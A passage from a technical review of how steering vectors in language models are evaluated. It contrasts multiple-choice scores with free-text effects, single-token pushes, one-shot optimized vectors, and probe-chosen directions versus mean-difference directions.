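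The argument therefore holds only if the reply begins with an answer letter. A reply to an ordinary question might begin with "I" or "As", and almost any answer can follow those words. One could still compute the logit difference between "A" and "B" at that position, but the model is very unlikely to write either token.

The lack of a letter also affects how to build the vector because, as Hundia and colleagues point out, no single token represents a free-text answer. They consider recording activations just before the reply starts or at its last token, or averaging them over all its tokens. A vector for free text may therefore differ from the multiple-choice vector for the same behavior.

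Tan and colleagues also cite earlier findings that multiple-choice and open-ended results generally correlate. The table above comes from one of the studies they cite, and it only weakly supports using multiple-choice scores to predict how steering affects open-ended answers for any particular behavior.

### Averages and the inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues looked at individual questions as well as averages, using 40 sets of questions and two models, Llama 2 7B and a 14B Qwen model. For each question, they measured the logit difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. They call its slope steerability. The slope is positive when the vector shifts the answer in the intended direction and negative when it shifts the answer in the opposite direction.

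The slopes varied widely within every set, and for several behaviors almost half of the questions had negative slopes. An average can hide this. A vector with a slope of 3 on half of the questions and −1 on the other half has the same average as a dependable vector with a slope of 1 on every question. But it would have the opposite of the intended effect on half of the questions.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, found a related problem on questions where Llama 2 7B already preferred the desired answer. On those questions, adding the mean-difference vector lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviors they tested, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The same type of vector had the best overall average of the four they compared, so its gains must have come from the other questions.

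Some of the variation comes from the multiple-choice format. Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters when they built their vectors, or "Yes" and "No" where those were the answers. Steering still worked better when the desired answer had a particular label, which was B in one dataset about corrigibility and A in one about self-awareness. The labels explained a large part of the variation between questions in some datasets and very little in others.

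This makes it harder to predict free text from multiple choice, because free text has no answer letters. Wrong-way effects that depend on the letters could disappear in free text, but so could some of the intended effects. A multiple-choice score could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well steering works in free text.

Multiple-choice results predict other multiple-choice results fairly well, even with a different prompt or model. Tan and colleagues placed instructions before the questions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, and compared steerability with and without them. Across behaviors and types of instruction, the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Behaviors that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a correlation of 0.77.

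### An early test on open-ended prompts

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, gave an early example of a steering vector that worked on a multiple-choice question but failed when the model wrote its own answer. They steered Llama 2 7B toward corrigibility and told it that they would like to make its tone more formal. Given two choices, the model picked the one that authorized the change, but when the prompt left out the choices, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization.

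However, Panickssery and colleagues had already published a reply from the same model to the same question, also without answer choices, and in that reply the steered model did authorize the change. Differences in implementation or sampling could explain why the two replies differ. A single reply is weak evidence either way, and the average over 50 prompts in the table above suggests that the corrigibility vector has some effect on free text.

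Pres and colleagues also ran a more systematic test. For each of three behaviors (truthfulness, short-sightedness and corrigibility), they took 50 open-ended prompts from Panickssery and colleagues and had GPT-4 write two continuations of each prompt, one that matched the behavior and one that opposed it. They measured the log-likelihood of each text, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, with and without steering. After rescaling these values, they averaged the changes over the cases in which the unsteered model favored the behavior least.

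In their results, the first number in each pair is how much steering raised the likelihood of matching texts, and the second is how much it lowered the likelihood of opposing texts, so positive numbers are good in both places. The first row is for Inference-Time Intervention, which shifts selected attention heads along a direction that probes associate with truth. The other rows are for contrastive activation addition.

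| Intervention | Hardest 25% | Hardest 50% | Hardest 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward truthfulness (Inference-Time Intervention) | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.06, 0.07 | 0.05, 0.06 |
| Against hallucination | 0.03, 0.04 | 0.02, 0.07 | 0.01, 0.06 |
| Toward corrigibility | −0.01, 0.04 | −0.001, 0.04 | −0.01, 0.003 |
| Toward short-sightedness | −0.02, 0.05 | −0.03, 0.05 | −0.03, 0.05 |
| Toward hallucination | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.01 |
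| Toward sycophancy | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.003 |

They scored the sycophancy vector on truthful and hallucinated texts, so its row shows a possible side effect and doesn't test sycophancy. The corrigibility vector did not make corrigible texts more likely. The sum of the two numbers in a pair is the change in the model's preference between the two kinds of text. For corrigibility, this change is 0.03 on the hardest quarter of cases and slightly below zero on the hardest three quarters. For Inference-Time Intervention, it is 0.16 and 0.11, respectively.

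Pres and colleagues conclude that contrastive activation addition works less well than earlier reports suggested. But their measure is also a proxy, because it scores texts that GPT-4 wrote in advance rather than the steered model's own output. They acknowledge that GPT-4's wording may differ from Llama's. A steered model could write more short-sighted answers while assigning a lower probability to the short-sighted answers GPT-4 wrote.

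Something like this may well have happened. By their measure, the short-sightedness vector made short-sighted texts less likely. Panickssery and colleagues steered the same model at the same layer with half the strength and graded the model's own replies. In that test, short-sightedness had the largest free-text effect of all seven behaviors. Next-token effects that never reach the text could also cause such a disagreement. The likelihood study is now mainly of historical interest, since it covers one model from 2023, but it shows that a test can use open-ended prompts without measuring free text.

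### The same frozen interventions in both formats

Raj's study from November 2026 is the strongest test so far, because he fixed each intervention before he compared the two formats. He tested the same seven behaviors as Panickssery and colleagues on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. He kept the test questions separate from those he used to build and tune the vectors. The test sets ranged from 68 questions for corrigibility to 300 for sycophancy and hallucination.

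To choose a layer, Raj compared all layers at α = 1 and α = −1, and then tried strengths from −2 to 2 at nine layers around the best one. He kept the layer with the largest combined gain from steering toward and against the behavior. With the layer fixed, he chose the strength as follows:

maximize gain(α), subject to L_k(α) ≥ −ε for every benchmark k

Here L_k is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark k. The benchmarks were MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). The limit ε was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and α = 0 was always allowed. Raj made no further changes after this step.

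This search covered more than 100 combinations of layer and strength for each behavior and model, about as many as the grid of 110 considered earlier. Even so, the 109 frozen interventions had nearly the same behavior gains on new questions, with an average difference of 0.019 between an intervention's two gains. The candidates apparently differed enough to outweigh the chance effects of which questions he drew.

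The capability limits held less reliably on new questions. With a limit of 1 point, 24 interventions had a nonzero strength, and 23 of them still had a clear behavior gain on new questions, but only 9 of the 24 also stayed within the limit on new benchmark questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed both tests, and with a limit of 5 points, 43 of 56 did.

The result for the 1-point limit may look worse than it is. Suppose an intervention changes 4% of the answers on a benchmark of 1,500 questions, correcting as many as it spoils. Its true effect on accuracy is zero, but the confidence interval extends about 1 point in each direction, so the intervention would fail the test about half of the time. Raj also cautions that the low survival rate at this limit may partly reflect wide confidence intervals.

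Losses on other tasks are more worrying. Raj tested the interventions he had chosen under the 3-point limit on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that require a written solution. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points, though with only 64 problems, the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 conditions. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 6.6% on Wikipedia articles, and by more for stronger interventions. All three benchmarks used to select the interventions are multiple-choice, so the math result may be another case in which choosing an answer fails to predict writing one, although math is also a different skill.

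For the free-text test of sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, Raj used the interventions from the 3-point limit and 24 prompts per behavior. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol graded each reply from 0 to 4 without knowing which model had written it or whether steering was on. The last two columns below are calculated from his averages. The directional effect is half the difference between the scores for steering toward the behavior and steering against it. The shared shift is the average of those two scores minus the unsteered score.

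| Behavior | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered toward | Directional effect | Shared shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The table also shows that steering against refusal lowers the refusal score, but steering toward it doesn't raise the score above the unsteered level.

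The shared shift is about the same size for all three behaviors. This may be because a strong push in any direction disrupts the model a little, making its replies less accurate and less likely to follow its usual habits of agreeing or refusing. The losses in math and text prediction fit this. The calculation is rough, though, because Raj chose the strengths for the two directions separately.

A similar gap between multiple-choice and free-text results appeared for hallucination when Panickssery and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the multiple-choice questions instead of steering it. Training toward the accurate answers lowered the probability of the hallucinated letter from 0.81 to 0.32, but the hallucination grade in free text rose from 3.28 to 3.96.

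### Why the winner's curse does not explain Raj's result

The gains held up on new multiple-choice questions, so lucky selection cannot explain why interventions from the same frozen set failed in free text for hallucination and partly failed for refusal. The failure reflects a mismatch between multiple-choice scores and the model's behavior in free text.

A change of topic also doesn't explain why the vectors stopped working when the models had to write the answers themselves. Raj also tried the frozen hallucination vectors on two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a separate benchmark about common misconceptions, and the probabilities clearly moved the right way in 7 of 8 combinations of model and direction.

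Sycophancy showed almost the opposite pattern. Raj built vectors from questions about language-technology research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The effect had the right sign in 14 of 16 cases. Among vectors with a clear gain on the original topic, the median vector kept only 46.5% of that gain on the new one. Yet sycophancy was the behavior that responded properly in free text, so success on new multiple-choice questions is evidently a poor guide to success in writing.

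The free-text test used only 24 prompts, and all four models answered the same ones, so their scores are not fully independent. If the effect of steering varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point, an average over 24 prompts has a standard error of about 0.2, and the rise of 0.22 for hallucination could be chance. A safer conclusion is that steering against hallucination did not reduce it by much. The judge could also have inflated both steered scores by mistaking odd phrasing for fabrication, since Raj did not check its grades against human grades.

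The grades also leave out the worst failures, in which Llama 3.1 kept writing until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. This happened on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered it against refusal, and on 5 of 24 when he steered it toward hallucination. He removed those prompts for that model from all three conditions to keep the comparison fair. A test that measures only the probability of an answer letter cannot detect this failure.

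### Results that do carry over to free text

Im and Li's comparison of steering methods is more encouraging. They computed vectors as a mean difference, from the weights of a classifier, and with two versions of principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most. They ran all the tests on Llama 2 7B at layer 13. In multiple choice, the mean difference came first for all seven behaviors. For free text, they scored each method by GPT-4's grade at α = 1 minus the grade at α = −1. The mean difference came first for four behaviors and second to the classifier for the other three.

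The two methods based on principal components did poorly in both formats, so a researcher who picked a method by its multiple-choice results would have avoided the worst options. But the chosen method could still have a much smaller free-text effect than the best one. For corrigibility, the mean difference had a free-text effect of 2.28, which is 30% of the classifier's 7.58. For wealth seeking, the share was 17%. Averaged over all seven behaviors, the classifier had the larger free-text effect, 1.65 against 1.09, mostly because of corrigibility.

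Subtracting one steered grade from the other also hides any shift the two share. The mean-difference vector for refusal scored 10 when Panickssery and colleagues added it and 9.6 when they subtracted it. The 0.4 difference counts as a win, though both scores are far above the 4.62 they measured with no steering. Subtracting the vector should make the model refuse less, but it probably made the model refuse almost everything. The vectors from principal components scored around 4.5 in both directions, close to the score with no steering.

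Im and Li built separate vectors for free text, using questions followed by a written answer instead of a letter. They tuned the strength for the multiple-choice test but fixed it at 1 and −1 for free text. Their results therefore show that a method that works well in one format tends to work well in the other, but not whether a particular vector's multiple-choice score predicts its effect on free text.

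Steering vectors can work in free text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters as the models summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. They built each vector from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in one property, such as sentiment. They used middle-to-late layers and did not search for the best one. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the average sentiment of news summaries was −0.55 at α = −2, −0.08 without steering and 0.79 at α = 2. Steering also changed topic and readability on all three kinds of text.

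Toxicity hardly changed until the steering was very strong, and then the summaries often collapsed into repeated toxic words. Braun and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training counteracted the vector. For the other properties, models steered at strengths above 2 began to invent facts that suited the vector, such as happy events that were not in the original article. Such inventions would improve a sentiment score, so researchers who measure steering in free text also have to check whether the summary is still accurate.

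The study includes no multiple-choice scores, so it cannot show whether they would have predicted these results. It does show that steering vectors do not generally fail when a model writes freely.

### Ranking methods and predicting the effect of one vector

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because ranking methods is an easier task than predicting what one vector will do. Suppose, as a simplification, that

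free-text effect = c × multiple-choice effect

where c is a constant that differs between behaviors. For any positive c, however small, the method with the larger multiple-choice effect also has the larger free-text effect. The ranking of methods then carries over completely. But nobody can work out the free-text effect of a given vector without knowing c, and c varies enormously. In the results of Panickssery and colleagues, a change of 1 in the letter probability corresponds to 12.7 grade points for short-sightedness and only 0.04 for refusal. If c is zero, as it may be for hallucination in Raj's study, then even a perfect ranking of multiple-choice effects is useless for free text.

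Comparisons of methods also average over several behaviors, so an odd result for one behavior matters less. But a good average across coordination, refusal and wealth seeking doesn't help someone who wants to reduce hallucination in a particular product.

The type of behavior may matter too. A model can express a cheerful tone in nearly every sentence, so a vector that makes cheerful words more likely has many chances to take effect. Avoiding hallucination requires particular facts, and a fixed vector cannot supply facts that the model lacks. In multiple choice, the answer options already contain the facts, so the model only has to favor the more cautious option. This would explain why sentiment and sycophancy respond in free text while hallucination does not, but none of these studies tests this explanation directly.

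A steering vector's effect on free text in one setting does not always predict its effect in another. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* found that effects on writing traits changed considerably from the setting used to build the vectors to summaries and emails. On both models, vectors for second-person narration and for text organized under headers transferred poorly, while the effect of a vector for tweet-style writing became much stronger. More traits lost strength in summaries than in emails. Results on general questions are therefore still a proxy when tuning a vector for use in summaries.

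Raj collected free-text answers only for the interventions that scored best on multiple-choice questions. His results show that a reliable multiple-choice gain can come with no improvement in free text, but they don't show whether a different layer or strength would have reduced hallucination. To calculate recovery, he would also have needed free-text answers from the interventions that scored lower.

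## Effects measured on one prompt or one token

Measuring the change in one token's logit on one prompt takes a single forward pass per candidate, so a researcher can score thousands of SAE features, for example on one neutral prompt. But the generated text may stay the same even when the logit changes a great deal. The change may also not occur on other prompts, whereas a multiple-choice score averages over many questions.

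### The gap a push has to close

Suppose a model is about to describe a hotel. The leading next token, "lovely", has a probability of 0.6, and the token a researcher wants, "dreary", has a probability of 0.001. The gap between their logits is ln(0.6/0.001), or 6.4. If an intervention raises only the target's logit, by δ, the target's probability changes from p to

p·e^δ / (1 − p + p·e^δ)

Adding 4 to the logit of "dreary" makes it about 52 times as likely, but its probability is still only 5%, while that of "lovely" is still 57%. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit, the text does not change.

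| Push on "dreary" | Probability of "dreary" | Probability of "lovely" | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 60% | lovely |
| 4 | 5% | 57% | lovely |
| 6 | 29% | 43% | lovely |
| 7 | 52% | 29% | dreary |

On another prompt, the two leading tokens might have probabilities of 0.42 and 0.38, a logit gap of about 0.1. A shift of 0.2 toward the second token is then enough to change the top token. A logit change is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the gap.

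With random sampling, a push smaller than the gap can still change the output, and a steering vector that acts at every position can do so at each token. If "dreary" had a 5.2% chance at each of 20 positions, it would appear at least once in about 65% of texts. Real odds vary from word to word, though, and many systems sample at a temperature below 1, which widens every gap because the logits are divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.6, the push of 4 would leave "dreary" less than one fiftieth as likely as "lovely", compared with one eleventh at a temperature of 1.

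### Targets that rose thousands of ranks

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, tested whether such pushes change the text a model generates. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has layers that keep a running memory in a matrix, and each token adds an update to it. For each target token, Young computed the direction that should raise its logit and wrote it into one layer's memory at three consecutive positions. The model then generated 20 tokens by greedy decoding, and Young checked whether the target appeared anywhere in them. Young ran 1,200 trials at each of three strengths.

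At the best strength, three times the size of the model's own update, targets that had started between ranks 100 and 1,000 rose by a median of 517 places. They appeared in all 300 texts, compared with a third of the texts without the edit. Three other groups of targets did not fit the context and started much further down, many around rank 17,000. None of these targets ever appeared, although their median rises of 4,039, 16,800 and 17,526 places were 8 to 34 times as large as the first group's.

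Rank is misleading here because most tokens in a vocabulary are very unlikely to appear. Thousands of them have nearly the same probability, so a small increase can move a token past all of them. But a target ranked 500th may become likely a few words later, which is probably why a third of those targets appeared without any intervention.

The 100% figure needs some caution because Young chose the best strength from the same trials. The group's success rates at the three strengths were two thirds, 100% and two thirds, and these round fractions suggest that the 300 trials contain far fewer independent cases. A version of the edit for Mamba-2, another model with a running memory, had no effect on the text in 3,600 trials.

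Another of Young's experiments shows that a statistically clear effect can leave the model's text unchanged. Removing one learned feature from the memory lowered the log-probability of the token the feature supported most by a median of 0.116 (p ≈ 10⁻⁶). But that token's median rank was 68,485 before removal and 77,444 after, so the model was extremely unlikely to write it either way.

### One early word that changes the answer

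A change to one token can also redirect the text that follows. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. To make it handle harmful requests safely, they added a vector once, at the third token of the reasoning, and let the model continue freely. A separate safety model judged both the reasoning and the answer.

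The reasoning usually began "Okay, so I". The edit changed "I" to "the" in 256 of the 272 pairs of outputs they compared. To test whether this word mattered, they compared four conditions on two sets of harmful requests, with three random seeds. The table shows the change in the share of safe outputs, in percentage points.

| Condition | 273 requests | 450 requests |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 0 |
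| Vector added | +50.7 | +27.3 |
| Only the next token swapped | +49.6 | +26.8 |
| Vector added, original next token kept | −0.2 | +0.7 |

Swapping the word without changing the activations reproduced about 98% of the net gain. Adding the vector but keeping the original word changed almost nothing. These results apply to a vector added at a single position. A vector added at every token continues to change the activations as the text goes on, so its effect need not depend on any one word.

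The opening words strongly influence the output even without an edit. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues forced the reasoning to begin with "First,", the share of safe outputs on the smaller set rose from 28% to 64%, and with "First, let me think." it rose to 78%.

Their data also allow a rough test of how well next-token effects predict what the model writes. They trained a separate vector for each of the first five reasoning tokens and measured its effect on the next token in 276 prewritten texts. In the table below, the shift toward safety is the change in the next token's log-probability in safe texts minus the same change in unsafe texts. The last column is the gain in safe outputs when the model wrote freely in response to the 273 requests.

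| Token edited | KL divergence of next token | Shift toward safety | Gain in safe outputs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.000 | 0.000 | 6.4 |
| Second | 0.013 | −0.002 | 40.9 |
| Third | 0.093 | 0.314 | 49.7 |
| Fourth | 0.025 | 0.110 | 0.0 |
| Fifth | 0.001 | 0.008 | −1.8 |

Both next-token measures, KL divergence and the shift toward safety, rank the third token first. Editing there gained the most, so recovery is 100%. They rank the other tokens much less accurately. Both place the fourth token second, although editing there gained nothing. The shift toward safety also places the second token last, although editing there gained 41 points. The Spearman correlation with the gain is 0.5 for KL divergence and 0.1 for the shift, but five candidates are too few for a precise estimate.

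The logit gap may explain the miss at the second token, a comma that the model almost always follows with "so". The next-token measurements used vectors at about a tenth of their normal strength, which may have been too weak to displace "so".

### When one token is enough

A one-token effect predicts behavior when the token is a branching point, meaning that the rest of the text depends on which token the model writes there. An answer letter is a branching point if the model then defends the answer it picked. In the hotel example, "lovely" and "charming" would probably lead to much the same review, so an intervention that reliably swapped them would hardly change the rest of the text.

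*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from school math problems in which weakening a model's preference for common tokens changed one token and corrected the solution. In one, the unedited model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and left the birthday host out of the count. The edited model wrote "invited" instead and counted the host. In each case, the unedited model already ranked the better token second or third, so the edit only had to change the scores slightly. The study presents these cases as illustrations, and they don't show how often such an edit helps.

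Branching points are hard to recognize by eye. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses a model's confidence to choose where to branch into alternative solutions to competition math problems. The most common branching tokens were symbols, variables and digits such as "=", "x" and "2".

Uncertainty about the next token is not a reliable sign either, because the model's probability may be split between two ways of saying the same thing, such as "company" and "company's". *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), which gives this example, instead swaps in an alternative token, has the model write the rest several times, and checks whether the outcome changes. This requires generating text, but a researcher can do it once for a type of prompt and then use the token score, which takes little compute, for every candidate. The position where the choice of token changes the outcome may move if the prompt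 changes, though. After the forced openings in *REACT*, the most effective position was the fourth token the model wrote itself.

### Vectors optimized on one example

A mean difference usually averages over many examples, but a researcher can also train a steering vector on just one. The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the vector v. For a prompt x and a text y that the model should write, the loss is

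L₊ = −Σ log P(y_k | x, y_1 … y_(k−1); v)

where the sum runs over the tokens of y. For a text the model should avoid, it is

L₋ = −Σ log(1 − P(y_k | x, y_1 … y_(k−1); v))

Minimizing the sum of the two makes the first text more likely and the second less likely. Because v has thousands of adjustable numbers and is fitted to one example, it may reflect details that matter only for that example, so the researcher has to test v on other inputs.

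In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, Shi, Yang and Liu (2026) optimized a steering vector on one example for models that describe images. They wanted LLaVA-v1.5 to stop mentioning objects that were not in the picture. They trained the vector on one image with a better and a worse caption, both written by the model. They based their loss on work by Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), who had used vectors optimized on single examples to change safety-relevant behavior in text models, and added a term that kept the vector near a reference direction.

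To choose the image, they sampled several outputs for each example in a pool and picked the example whose outputs varied most in quality. For comparison, they also trained vectors on ten randomly chosen examples. All figures below are percentages. F1 is a combined score that rewards mentioning real objects and penalizes mentioning invented ones.

| Vector | Captions with an invented object | Real objects mentioned | F1 |
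|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 81.0 | 73.0 |
| Random example (average of ten) | 24.6 | 67.4 | 74.4 |
| Selected example | 25.8 | 77.6 | 79.9 |

The vectors from random examples generalized, more than halving the share of captions with an invented object. But the model also mentioned far fewer real objects, so part of the improvement came from saying less. The vector from the selected example gave nearly the same reduction, with a drop in real objects only a quarter as large. Finding that example required generating many outputs, however, so the method needs more data than the phrase "one-shot" suggests.

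The vector from the selected example also worked in another format. On three collections of images, it raised average accuracy by 3 to 6 points on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. But steering the middle layers at strengths above 1 increased hallucination.

*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* reports that a vector trained on one arithmetic prompt raised a small language model's accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%. The gain is large, but it comes from one vector and one type of problem.

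An effect trained with a single prompt wording can also carry over to other wordings. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) trained extra input tokens that made vision-language models rely on a particular visual cue, always with the same question wording. With nine other wordings, the effect stayed within 7 percentage points of its size with the original wording.

More training data does not guarantee that a vector will generalize further. *Beyond Owls* (2026) optimized a vector on 48,000 examples of a task that takes four integers as input. The vector worked on new integers but failed on altered inputs, such as the same integers written out as words. Testing only on new integers would have missed this failure.

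### What one prompt can establish

If an intervention changes the answer on one prompt, the effect is possible, which can be useful to know when testing, for instance, whether a model has an ability it doesn't normally show. But one success is little evidence of how often the effect occurs. If the intervention works on one randomly drawn prompt, its true success rate could still be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. After ten successes on ten random prompts, the lower limit is 74%, and after 30 out of 30 it is 90%. If the researcher trained the vector on the tested prompt, or chose it because it worked there, the success sets no useful lower limit.

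An effect measured on one prompt can also have the opposite sign on other inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that even vectors with a positive average effect often shift the model's behavior in the wrong direction on individual inputs.

A failure on one prompt is weak evidence as well. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested steering vectors meant to make models acknowledge in their reasoning that a cue in the prompt had influenced them. On one model, steering worked consistently only on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Vectors built from the other datasets also worked on GPQA, even when they had no effect on the data they came from, so a researcher who tested them only on that data would have discarded some that worked on GPQA.

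Side effects are especially easy to miss. When Raj steered Llama 3.1 toward hallucination, the model failed to stop writing on 5 of 24 prompts. A test on one of those prompts, picked at random, would have missed the problem 79% of the time. If a side effect occurred at the same rate across a large pool of prompts, a test on ten of them would still miss it about 10% of the time. Some side effects appear only on a different kind of prompt. Adding the *REACT* vector to every request raised refusals of harmless instructions from 5.3% to 10.7%, which no test on harmful requests could have revealed. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues avoided most of this increase by using a classifier to decide when to apply the vector.

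Using one prompt to choose among candidates also worsens the winner's curse. If the candidates' average effects vary as much as a single candidate's effect varies from prompt to prompt, then by the earlier formula only half of the winner's lead on one prompt is real, compared with 91% on ten prompts. Measuring a token score on ten prompts takes far less computation than generating one long answer.

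## Probe accuracy as a guide to where and how to steer

Scoring a candidate by probe accuracy takes even less computation than measuring its effect on one token. A researcher runs the model once on a set of labeled examples, stores the activations, and can then train a probe for every layer or attention head without running the model again. If the most accurate probe also marked the best place to intervene, researchers would not have to test interventions anywhere else.

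Inference-Time Intervention, which did best in Pres and colleagues' likelihood tests, uses probe accuracy to choose where to steer. Li and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, trained a probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones. They ranked the heads by probe accuracy on held-out examples and shifted the outputs of only the highest-ranked heads while the model wrote its answer. Later researchers have often used probe accuracy to choose a layer for a steering vector.

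Using probe accuracy to choose where to steer assumes that a property is easiest to change where it is easiest to read. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* that researchers rarely state this assumption and hardly ever test it. People make a similar assumption about directions when they use a probe's weight vector as a steering vector. Li and colleagues had already found evidence against this second assumption. They used probes to choose which heads to shift, but shifting them along the mean difference worked better than shifting them along the probes' weights.

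### Why a good reading direction can steer badly

Let δ be the mean difference and Σ the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much each activation varies among examples of the same class and which activations vary together. A probe that reads along the direction w separates the two classes by

d = (w·δ) / √(wᵀΣw)

The numerator is the gap between the class averages, and the denominator is the spread within a class. If both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The direction with the highest AUROC is then

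w = Σ⁻¹δ

Given enough examples, logistic regression, the usual kind of probe, approaches the same direction on such data. The factor Σ⁻¹ makes the probe favor directions with little noise. It also makes the probe use activations that carry no information about the property if they help cancel noise in the ones that do.

For example, suppose an activation vector has only two numbers, x and y. The property raises x by 1 on average and leaves y unchanged, so δ = (1, 0). Within each class, both numbers have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because both rise with the length of the text. A probe that uses x alone has an AUROC of 0.76. But most of the noise in x can be predicted from y, and a probe that uses x − 0.9y subtracts it. The gap between the class means is still 1, but the standard deviation within each class falls from 1 to 0.44, which raises the AUROC to 0.95.

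Suppose that the later layers respond only to x. A push of length 1 along the mean difference raises x by 1. A push of the same length along the probe's direction, (1, −0.9), raises x by only 0.74 and lowers y by 0.67. The change in y does not affect the target behavior, but it may disturb anything else that depends on y. It also produces an unusual activation, since x and y normally rise and fall together.

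If the later layers instead subtracted 0.9y from x, a push along the probe's direction would change their result by 1.35, compared with 1 for a push along the mean difference. The best reading direction usually differs from the mean difference, but which of them steers better depends on what the rest of the model computes.

### Directions between the probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on a whole family of directions. With fewer labeled examples than activation dimensions, nobody can invert an estimate of Σ, so they added a constant λ:

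w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, scaled to length 1

Here I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the best classifier, and a large λ gives the mean difference. In the two-number example the family looks like this:

| λ | Direction before scaling | AUROC as a probe | Rise in x from a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 10 | (1, −0.08) | 0.78 | 0.997 |
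| Infinite (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1 |

They applied 14 such directions to a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model with 8 to 12 billion parameters, for truthfulness and for the sentiment of reviews. They measured the effect on truthfulness as the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one, and the effect on sentiment as the change in the odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

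A direction can look better at steering just because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at the same level of side effects, measured as the average KL divergence of next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences. They set this level between 0.001 and 0.003, so their main results describe very gentle steering. The best steering direction was still well toward the mean difference when they allowed up to four times as much divergence.

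Probing worked best when λ was close to τ, the average within-class variance per activation. Probes there had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was strongest at much larger λ, between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe changed the answer margin only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the mean difference.

They then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For each combination, they collected the directions that scored within one standard error of the best, once for probing and once for steering. The steering group was closer to the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations, and in 55 of those the two groups did not overlap.

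The size of the loss is less consistent. In the main sentiment test, the probe's input was up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker also ran a version that used the same kind of text for probing and steering. The table shows the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the mean difference's effect.

| Model | Truthfulness, main test | Truthfulness, matched texts | Sentiment, main test | Sentiment, matched texts |
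|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 21% | 29% | 76% | 22% |
| Qwen | 25% | 19% | 79% | 34% |
| Gemma | 64% | 130% | 100% | 54% |

In Gemma, with matched texts, the direction near the best probe beat the mean difference on truthfulness, mostly because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect by two thirds. Directions between the probe and the mean difference steered sentiment 27% to 56% more than the mean difference did in the main test, but with matched texts this gain vanished in two of the three models. The mean difference is a sensible default, and a small gain found by searching for a better direction may well disappear when the prompt changes.

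The two-number example suggests a reason for the general pattern, and Sadeghi and Becker checked it. If only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference changes behavior, then

effect of w ÷ effect of δ ≈ (strength allowed for w ÷ strength allowed for δ) × cosine of the angle between w and δ

Directions at the probe's end of the family had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the side-effect limit allowed pushing only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along them. Predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 across the 14 directions. The predictions for Gemma were all too low, so some of the push that isn't along the mean difference evidently steers too.

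This is a mismatch between the proxy and the behavior. More labeled examples would estimate the AUROC more precisely, but they might make the probe worse for steering, because a better estimate of Σ lets the probe rely more on canceling noise.

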